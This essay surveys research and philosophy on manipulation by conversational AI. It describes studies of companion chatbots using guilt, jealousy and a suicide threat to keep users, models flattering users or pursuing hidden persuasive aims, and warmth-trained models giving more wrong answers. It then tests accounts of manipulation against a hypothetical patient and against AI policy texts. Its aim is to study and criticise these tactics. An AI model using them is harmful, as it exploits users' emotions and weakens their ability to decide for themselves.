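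*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much purer case of choosing messages by their results. In some of the experiments, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn of a political conversation. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicted which reply would be most persuasive, and the person saw only that one. This is like the charity that posts whichever letter raises more money, except that the selection happens at every turn. Klenk would judge both cases the same way.

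### What chatbots do unprompted

Poungpeth and colleagues studied how chatbots influence people without being told to persuade them. They turned 40 Reddit posts into opening questions about marketing, politics, mental health and how things work. A model wrote the user's side of each conversation in one of 15 styles, such as venting or arguing. The 6,000 conversations included a comparison set in which the chatbots had instructions to persuade. Without those instructions, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique.

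The list of 40 techniques includes giving a logical argument and citing evidence, so a reply that uses one is not necessarily manipulative. Logical arguments appeared in 68.9% of the chatbots' replies, and framing appeared in 34.3%. Among popular human comments on the same Reddit posts, 63.4% used at least one of the techniques. The human comments appealed to negative emotions more often than the chatbots did, by about 10 percentage points.

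Poungpeth and colleagues were therefore measuring the means of persuasion, and their count included much of what philosophers call rational persuasion. Because they had no real users, they couldn't show what state of mind the replies would leave anyone in. Their count also doesn't show whether the encouragement fitted the person's situation. For example, a depressed student who is told that things can improve may be hearing something true that she has stopped believing.

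In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring how models choose their means of influence. They tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios with simulated users, and had another model judge both the replies and the private reasoning each model wrote before replying. If a model wrote "sound worried so that she keeps talking" in that reasoning, it would be evidence of why the model sounded worried. In the emotional support scenarios, flattering feedback and encouragement to depend on the chatbot were especially common.

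However, a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its reply. Each scenario also gave the model a hidden instruction about its main objective, so these results don't show how it would treat a user without such an instruction. The instructions seem to matter, since both harmful and benign system prompts strongly affected the tactics of one model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

### When users say goodbye

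Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. Many earn more when people use them longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. A language model wrote the user's messages for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list. They did this 200 times with each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

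Across five of the six apps, 37.4% of chatbot replies to users saying goodbye were manipulative. The rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Common tactics included suggesting that the user was leaving too soon and implying that the chatbot would suffer if they left. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and sold no premium extras, produced no manipulative replies.

We can't tell from these figures why the apps replied as they did. A company might have asked for clingy replies, or a model might have learned them from romantic fiction. On three of the apps the researchers chatted with popular characters, and some of those may be clingy by design. The result for Flourish suggests that a company can avoid such replies.

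To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Jessie gave one of six fixed replies, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average time people stayed (seconds) | Average messages they sent |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 |
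| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 |

All five tactics kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye, but the neediest one was the least effective. The researchers also asked people how they had felt, and found no sign that guilt or enjoyment explained why they stayed. Curiosity seemed to explain the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages. Among 250 people who wrote back after one of the five tactics, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite, including one who told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too."

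This experiment measured what people did and how they said they felt. It can't show what guilt does in a long relationship, because no participant had known Jessie for more than 15 minutes. In a further experiment, "one more thing" worked as well after 5 minutes as after 15, but the researchers didn't make that comparison for the needier replies.

Staying longer doesn't necessarily mean the user made a mistake. If Jessie has something interesting to add, the user's curiosity is reasonable. But if the line is only a hook, the user stays because of a false impression, and an account of manipulation as trickery can explain what is wrong with the line.

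People seem to mind this tactic less than the others. De Freitas and colleagues showed the replies to another 1,137 people, who rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. But only the needy reply, the grab and the complaint about not getting an answer made them more inclined to stop using the app. A company that tracked only cancellations would therefore have little reason to drop the tactic that kept people longest.

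### Longer relationships

Chen and Hiniker's interviews give some idea of what happens over months. They spoke to 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 of them shared parts of their chats. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), which seems to draw on the same interviews, dates them to spring and summer 2026.

One man told his AI companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he asked what was worrying it. Another companion kept asking a woman whether she really loved it, even though she repeatedly swore that she did. A third reacted jealously when a woman mentioned her boyfriend, so she started calling him her "boy best friend". When another woman tried to break up with her companion, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't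 a real person, but the threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

Like Hansel's sulk, these messages seem to create reasons for the listener, but only if the companion has feelings to hurt. Users often felt responsible for the companion anyway. Guilt may therefore matter more in these relationships than in a 15-minute chat with Jessie, although the interviews can't show how much guilt affected what people did.

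Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design these systems to keep users. They give vivid evidence of how the systems influenced users and the state this left them in, but they had no access to the companies' instructions or training methods. The companion that threatened suicide was a character another user had created, based on someone in a book who had a mental illness, so its threat might have come from the story it was acting out rather than from any plan to keep customers. The researchers also recruited people through social media and by contacting those who had posted about their relationships, so we can't use the interviews to estimate how common such behaviour is.

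### Attempts and effects

Researchers at Google DeepMind studied manipulative attempts separately from their effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, published in March 2026, reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a choice between two food supplements. Some then read cards that favoured one side. Others talked to the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them to take one side. In one version, the model was also told to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and guilt, while in the other it was told only to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone.

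In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one such cue when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. But people who talked to the instructed model were not significantly more likely to change their views or act on them. The instructions did affect one measure of belief in the investment task and both in the supplement task, so attempts and effects are sometimes related.

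People were also less likely to be persuaded when the model had appealed to fear or guilt. The model may have tried fear because they were already resisting, so this correlation doesn't show that the appeals made them harder to persuade. People tended to change their beliefs more in conversations where the model maligned other people, but that is also only a correlation.

These experiments measure how the AI tried to influence people and what they thought afterwards, but not whether their beliefs got worse. The measured effect also includes people who changed their minds because of a good argument. Counting fear appeals doesn't show whether the fear was out of proportion to the danger.

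Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar gap. They had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice. In some conversations, the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as making people more reliant on AI for emotional support. The researchers tried four existing automated methods of spotting manipulation or judging persuasion, and none predicted how far people's beliefs moved. A company that checked its chatbot only for manipulative language could therefore miss the conversations that influenced people most. Measuring only changes in belief would miss failed attempts, which Noggle and Klenk both count as acting manipulatively.

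### Facts and feelings

The largest of these studies suggests that facts persuade people better than most other techniques. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in the UK each talk to one of 19 models about political issues. They told the models to use one of eight strategies, including telling stories and presenting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values. The most effective strategy was to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

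The facts were often wrong, which makes this result less encouraging than it seems for anyone who hopes that people respond to reasons. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to emphasise information, raters judged 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing the reply most likely to persuade, as described earlier, also made some models slightly less accurate.

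Hackenburg and colleagues measured people's views after the chat and part of how the models influenced them, by counting the checkable claims each model made. Models that made more claims were generally more persuasive. This may be because people weighed the evidence, or because the sheer amount of it impressed them. Few people can check 25 claims about rail subsidies during a nine-minute chat. McKenna's example of the selective historian suggests that a calm, factual tone may hide a bad case at least as well as an emotional tone.

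The strategies also aren't a direct test of emotion against fact, because a moving story can contain plenty of facts. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Simchon and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues that comes closer. That work suggests that emotionally framed messages from AI persuade people less than logical ones do.

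In their own experiment, 320 people used a model's predictions to make judgements such as whether a student had passed a course. People followed a prediction more often when it came with a written explanation, whether the prediction was right or wrong, and their judgements were no more accurate overall. The explanations varied in how persuasive they were, not specifically in how emotional they were. The experiment therefore shows that people can rely too much on reasons that sound good, but it doesn't show how emotion changes that effect.

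Findings about how AI influences opinions may also be a poor guide to companion apps, whose owners want people's time more than their agreement. A message such as "One more thing" could keep a user talking without containing any facts.

### Warmth and mistakes

One of the women Chen and Hiniker interviewed told her AI companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It answered that retreating protected her from getting hurt and was "actually a very smart thing to do". She came to trust it more and asked for its judgement more often. The reply's warmth may have made it easier to accept without making it good advice.

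Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether training models to be warmer makes them less accurate. They took 3,667 real exchanges, rewrote the chatbot's replies in a warmer style while keeping the content, and trained five models on the results. They then tested the warm and original versions on factual and medical questions, common misconceptions, and conspiracy theories. The warm versions gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 11 points when the user also stated a false belief.

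The increase in errors from warmth was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, compared with 6.8 points for the same questions with nothing personal added. This undermines the best argument for a gentle tone, which is that it helps upset people take in the facts. If Nadia's chatbot is warm in this way, her grief makes it more likely to be wrong about the debt.

Retraining alone doesn't seem to explain the errors, because two models that the researchers trained on colder replies were about as accurate as the originals, or better. Asking for warmth in a system prompt also led to more errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

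The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026) describes a warm model that, when asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina, replied that many people believe he did, whereas the original model said he had killed himself in Berlin. The university reports that errors rose by 10 to 30 points, more than the average increase in the 2025 version of the paper.

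The experiment measured whether the replies were accurate. It had no real users, so it can't show how many people would believe the mistakes. The researchers simulated sadness by adding a sentence to each question. All five models date from 2024, and developers may since have found ways to make models warm without making them less accurate.

Ibrahim and colleagues weren't trying to make the models mislead anyone. The extra errors wouldn't be manipulation under Noggle's 1996 definition, for the same reason that Dr Lowe didn't manipulate Colin when she sincerely overestimated his danger. But a company that read these results and kept its models warm only because customers liked it would be harder to defend.

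### Showing people the influence

Pointing out manipulation should weaken it if it works by staying hidden. In a study from October 2026, Smith and colleagues had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some of them used an interface that labelled the chatbot's tactics and explained how they worked and what aims they might serve. These participants' beliefs moved towards the chatbot's goal 78% less than those of participants who saw no labels.

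This large difference fits the hidden-influence view, but the interface revealed the chatbot's aim as well as its tactics. If you learn that an adviser is working against you, you have good reason to discount the advice, even if the adviser gave it openly. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing some people only the tactics and others only the aim.

Smith and colleagues varied how visible the method of influence was and measured people's resulting state of mind. They didn't test the labels on an honest chatbot, so we don't know whether the labels would have made people just as suspicious of good advice. If a label saying "emotional pressure" appeared under the chatbot's condolences, Nadia might stop believing what it told her about the debt, even if the information was correct.

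## What an AI system would have to know to follow each standard

A developer who wants a chatbot not to manipulate people has to turn some account of manipulation into a rule the chatbot can follow. Each family of accounts leads to a different rule, and each rule would require the chatbot to know different things about the user.

Suppose Leila's hospital posts her neck scan report online before a doctor has spoken to her. The report describes a suspicious lump in her thyroid and recommends a biopsy. At eleven at night she pastes it into an AI assistant, writes that she is shaking, and asks whether she has cancer. About 5 in 100 lumps like hers are cancer, and doctors can cure most of those. (These figures are invented.) The assistant could start with the 95 harmless lumps or the 5 cancerous ones, sound soothing or serious, and explain everything that night or only the next step.

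### How Leila deliberates

Hanna's version of the bypassing account would give the rule "don't use non-rational means that make her deliberation worse". To follow it, the assistant has to predict how each reply would affect her thinking. If it starts with the 5 cancers, she may take in nothing after the word "cancers". If it reassures her too much, she may not book the biopsy.

Her message is weak evidence about this, because it shows that she is frightened but not whether she can still follow a percentage. The assistant also needs a standard for what counts as worse thinking. It might use how she thinks when she is calm, but it may never have talked to her then.

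A rule against hidden influence is much easier to follow. The assistant could disclose its influence by writing, "I'll start with the reassuring part, because you sound frightened." But this rule wouldn't stop it from openly pleading with her to stay and talk.

### Which emotions fit

Under a rule based on the trickery account, the assistant should not give Leila emotions that don't fit her situation or are out of proportion to it. The assistant can work out partly from the scan how much fear is fitting, since that depends on how likely cancer is and how well doctors can treat it. But it also depends on what she stands to lose. Thyroid surgery can damage the nerves that control the voice. If Leila sings for a living, she has more to fear from an operation than most patients do, and the scan report wouldn't show that she sings.

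Hope depends even more on the person. Doctors sometimes monitor a small thyroid cancer instead of operating, so the assistant might try to encourage Leila by telling her she may never need surgery. That is a reason for hope only if she wants to avoid surgery. If she couldn't bear to live with an untreated cancer, the same news might frighten her. She may not know yet whether she would prefer surgery or monitoring.

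How much the rule demands also depends on whose standard it uses. Noggle's 1996 standard only requires the assistant to avoid making Leila more or less worried than it estimates she should be. An objective standard also requires that estimate to be right. Noggle's standard is easier to meet, but it does little for Leila if the assistant has misread the scan. It also assumes that the assistant has something like an opinion about how worried she should be.

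### How the assistant chose its reply

Following a rule based on Klenk's account seems to require much less knowledge, because the rule concerns how the assistant chose the message. An auditor who found that a company had kept whichever style of reply made people chat longest would have good evidence of indifference, without knowing anything about Leila's thyroid or her singing.

But the assistant has to choose which reasons to reveal. It could tell Leila that a biopsy is quick, that most lumps are harmless, that surgery can affect the voice, or a dozen other things. To choose well, it needs to know which of these matter to her, and the trickery rule required much of the same knowledge.

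The two rules differ more in how mistakes count under them. Suppose the assistant tries to show Leila her reasons but leaves out the risk to her voice because it doesn't know that she sings. It has missed an important reason, but on Klenk's definition it hasn't manipulated her. So a system needs less knowledge to follow this rule than to achieve the rule's purpose. Even so, a system that never tried to find out what its users cared about would look negligent.

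The assistant could ask. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, discusses a similar case, in which someone with a difficult diagnosis may want to talk about it without hearing how likely a treatment is to work. Claude may therefore have to find out gently what they want to know.

But asking "Do you want to know the chance that it's cancer?" could suggest that the chance is high, just as a surgeon's choice of words can reveal her opinion. The assistant could add that the figure is lower than many people fear, but that reveals most of the answer. And if Leila says she only wants to hear that everything is fine, the assistant would find it hard to tell whether she has thought this through or is saying it out of fear.

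The knowledge that would help the assistant follow these rules would also help it manipulate Leila. Klenk gives the example of Ava, the android in the film *Ex Machina*, who understands what a lonely engineer needs, pretends to love him so that he will free her, and then leaves him to die. A company that knew how Leila thinks when she is frightened could use that knowledge to explain her scan well or to sell her a private one. Rules that require detailed knowledge of users therefore give companies a respectable reason to collect it.

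### Manipulation without an intention

Suppose the assistant ends its answer with "I'm here all night if the worry comes back." Nobody at the company wrote this line or thought about people like Leila. The system learned to produce such lines because they lengthened conversations in training. Most of the definitions discussed so far depend on what the influencer intends or disregards, and it isn't clear that anyone here intended or disregarded anything.

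Graff (2025) raises this problem for social media in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*. Alice scrolls through photos of her friends at parties and starts to feel dissatisfied with her quiet evenings. Then an advertisement for concert tickets appears, and she buys two. The platform's algorithm has learned that people like her click on such advertisements after seeing photos like these.

If this is manipulation, someone or something presumably intended it, and Graff considers three candidates. The first is the company, but philosophers disagree about whether companies have intentions of their own, and their carefully controlled public statements are poor evidence of any they have. The second is the employees, but each of them may plausibly deny having intended the result. The third is the algorithm, but people who want to restrain platforms shouldn't rest their case on the controversial claim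 that an algorithm has intentions.

Pepp and colleagues, whose view Graff describes, instead hold that a behaviour that influences someone in a certain way is manipulation only if its tendency to have that influence partly explains why it occurs. In another version of the story, Alice's friend Brandon happens to message her about the concert while she is feeling low. He would have sent the message whatever her mood, so its effect on people in low spirits doesn't explain why he sent it. But the effect of party photos on people like Alice does help explain why the platform showed them to her.

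The offer to stay up all night meets this condition, but so does a clear explanation of biopsies if the assistant learned to give it because it helps people understand. Pepp and colleagues offer only a necessary condition, so we need another account of which effects are objectionable.

Klenk's functional version would count the offer as manipulative if it is there to keep people talking and not to show them reasons. But the earlier difficulty about the doctor's leaflet is worse here, because a reply has hundreds of features, such as the word "lump" instead of "nodule", and the aim of informing Leila won't explain most of them. The test makes sense only for features that affect what she thinks, feels or does.

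Klenk's separate theory of *being manipulated* depends even less on what the machine is like. He imagines that Iago turns out to be an android, and argues that whatever was wrong with Othello's state of mind would still be wrong with it. If so, a system without intentions could leave Leila manipulated, provided that an injustice explains what she does. We would then have to show that injustice, for example that the company took less care than it owed her.

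Graff doesn't think we have to decide whether any of this is manipulation. On the *autonomy risk view*, online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and the influencer could refrain from it. People are autonomous when they can respond to their reasons in making decisions, and when the reasons they act on fit their wider commitments and plans. If Alice had been trying to save money, buying her ticket might not meet the second condition.

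This view suits AI companies fairly well because they can study risks across many users without explaining any single reply. If 10,000 people ask about a worrying scan, a company might find out how many skip the biopsy and how many are still chatting at four in the morning. But it would still need some idea of what those people had reason to do and what they were committed to.

The two conditions are also very broad. Almost any service that answers medical questions will predictably mislead a few people, and its owners could always shut it down. So a regulator would have to decide how much risk is too much. Graff treats the features that make a platform risky as grounds for investigating it, but doesn't offer a precise test.

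A focus on autonomy could be too narrow. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock imagine an app called Breakthrough, whose designer wants people to live the lives they choose. It reminds a user, Cordula, of her goals and points out where social expectations have influenced her. She drops several old friends, starts training for a triathlon, and endorses these changes. Klenk and Hancock think she is autonomous but still seems manipulated, because she has handed so much of her life over to the app.

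If they are right, a regulator who looked only for threats to autonomy would overlook Breakthrough. But the example isn't very convincing. The app shows Cordula reasons, and its designer cares whether she sees them, so it doesn't seem to be manipulative under Klenk's own later definition.

### Whether engagement training makes a system indifferent

Suppose a company trains an assistant by rewarding it only for how long people keep talking to it. On Klenk's functional version, the assistant would be indifferent by design, because showing someone a reason affects its reward only if it affects how long they stay. It might still tell Leila the truth about her scan, because people tend to return to an assistant that gives good answers, but it would resemble the politician who argues well only while good arguments win votes.

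Real systems usually have more than one aim. Graff notes that social media platforms probably combine what their algorithms learn with settings chosen by staff, advertisers' preferences, and some removal of offensive posts. A company can reward an assistant both for accuracy and for keeping people interested. It then helps to ask how much accuracy the system would sacrifice to extend a conversation by ten minutes.

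Klenk asks what an influencer would have done in other circumstances. This is easier to answer for software than for a person, because a company can change one thing and run the system again.

Testers could write pairs of replies to people in Leila's position. Both replies in a pair would keep the person talking for the same length of time, but only one would explain what the report means. If the system chose the informative reply in about half of the pairs, it would seem to give no weight to informing people. Testers could also keep Leila's message the same but change the report to describe a lump with a 50 in 100 chance of being cancer. A system that responds to her reasons should then sound more serious and press her harder to see a doctor. If it offers the same comfort as before, it is probably responding only to her mood.

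Both tests require someone to judge which reply shows people more of their reasons, so the audit depends on some of the knowledge that the indifference rule seemed not to require. In a third test, which depends less on that knowledge, the company could train two copies of the assistant in the same way but reward only one for long conversations. If only the rewarded copy offers to stay up all night with Leila, the reward explains the offer.

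Graff objects to Pepp and colleagues' view that it is often impossible to explain what a complex learning system produces. It may be impossible to explain one sentence in one reply, but comparing two copies of the system would explain a general tendency, which a company would need to know before changing the system's training. But training a second copy is expensive, and outsiders can't do it unless the company cooperates. The system might also behave differently in artificial tests than with real users.

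### What Leila would endorse later

The philosopher Christian Tarsney proposes a standard for AI that doesn't depend on intentions. On his view, an AI-generated statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions (roughly, with the relevant information and time to think). It is deceptive if it leads them away from the beliefs they would endorse under those conditions. He thinks we should hold AI to stricter standards than we ordinarily apply to each other.

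Part of this has a precedent in Robert Goodin's 1980 test, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, depended on whether an influence was deceptive and whether it went against the "putative will" of the people subject to it. Tarsney's version better explains how to find out what someone's will is.

A company could check some of the results by asking people like Leila whether they were content with their decision once they had seen a specialist and slept on it. It should ask before the biopsy results arrive, since someone whose lump turned out to be harmless might regret the biopsy even if it was the sensible choice.

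During the conversation, though, the assistant would have to predict what a calmer and better-informed Leila would choose, which again depends on what she cares about. There may be no single answer, because she might endorse either of two choices even after thinking carefully, like the lung cancer patient with no settled preference between surgery and radiation.

The proposal also seems too lenient in one respect. Suppose the assistant dwells on what it is like to die of thyroid cancer until Leila is so frightened that she books the biopsy. She would endorse that choice under better conditions, so the assistant hasn't led her away from it. If she still knows that the chance of cancer is only 5 in 100, the assistant may not have deceived her either. Yet this closely resembles Dr Lowe's deliberate exaggeration, which all three families of accounts treat as manipulation.

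### Anthropic's constitution

In the January 2026 text of its constitution, Anthropic defines manipulation as an attempt to influence people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". This sounds like a bypassing account, but it doesn't specify which means are illegitimate. The accompanying instructions are more specific. Claude may appeal to emotions "in ways that are accurate and relevant", but must not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

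The requirement that an appeal be accurate and relevant is closer to a trickery account. Accuracy would rule out frightening Leila about a danger that doesn't exist, and relevance would rule out Jack's remark about Jill's job. The requirement doesn't mention proportion, so it's unclear whether it allows a true and relevant story that leaves Leila far too frightened. Other parts of the constitution help here. For example, Claude should never create false impressions through selective emphasis, so it would have to be careful with a story like the one in Priya's video.

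Claude should also have no hidden agendas, a requirement that would cover a motive like Dr Lowe's fee. So the constitution draws on more than one account of manipulation, though Anthropic's test for emotional appeals is closest to the trickery account.

In one of Anthropic's examples, someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude could say that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, and that the person's grief shows how much they cared. It needn't claim that nothing could have helped. Anthropic allows Claude to choose what to emphasise out of compassion, as long as it doesn't deceive the person.

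These principles cover only what Claude itself asserts. If Irving asked Claude to write a message that would make Tonya feel guilty about going abroad, Anthropic would want Claude to consider the harm the message might do, but Claude's own honesty wouldn't be at issue. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes, and that some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit the document.

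### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, last revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the document as organised around five values, one of which is human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

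In the previous *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and reports that this promise and the others OpenAI calls red lines are unchanged. The promise doesn't define manipulation, but because it also mentions autonomy, it comes closest to the bypassing accounts and to Graff.

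A new passage that Mowshowitz quotes is closer to Tarsney's proposal. The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. It can help someone reconsider an angry email, for example. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. Leila's assistant could therefore tell her that many people feel differently about a biopsy once they have talked to a doctor, but it shouldn't steer her towards one because it predicts she would thank it later. This avoids one danger of Tarsney's standard, that a system confident in its predictions might ignore what the user says.

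OpenAI also added guidance on using earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what people want. The assistant could learn from them that Leila sings. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't show a model what to do in difficult cases.

### The EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is binding law, and its ban on manipulative AI has applied since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques that meet three conditions. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

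The ban on subliminal techniques resembles the view that manipulation is hidden influence, and the condition about informed decisions resembles Hanna's definition. The ban applies whether distorting behaviour is a technique's objective or only its effect, so a company can't defend itself just by showing that it meant no harm. In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission adds that the ban can apply to a system because of manipulative techniques it learned in training. The Commission also distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as long as it is transparent and gives people accurate information.

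A separate part of Article 5 bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Those categories don't include temporary states, such as being frightened late at night.

The offer to stay up with Leila would probably be legal under Article 5, since losing a night's sleep is unlikely to count as significant harm. The law might apply if the assistant had learned to calm frightened people so thoroughly that some of them never booked their biopsies. A regulator would then have to show that the assistant's replies impaired these people's ability to decide, and that they would otherwise have booked.
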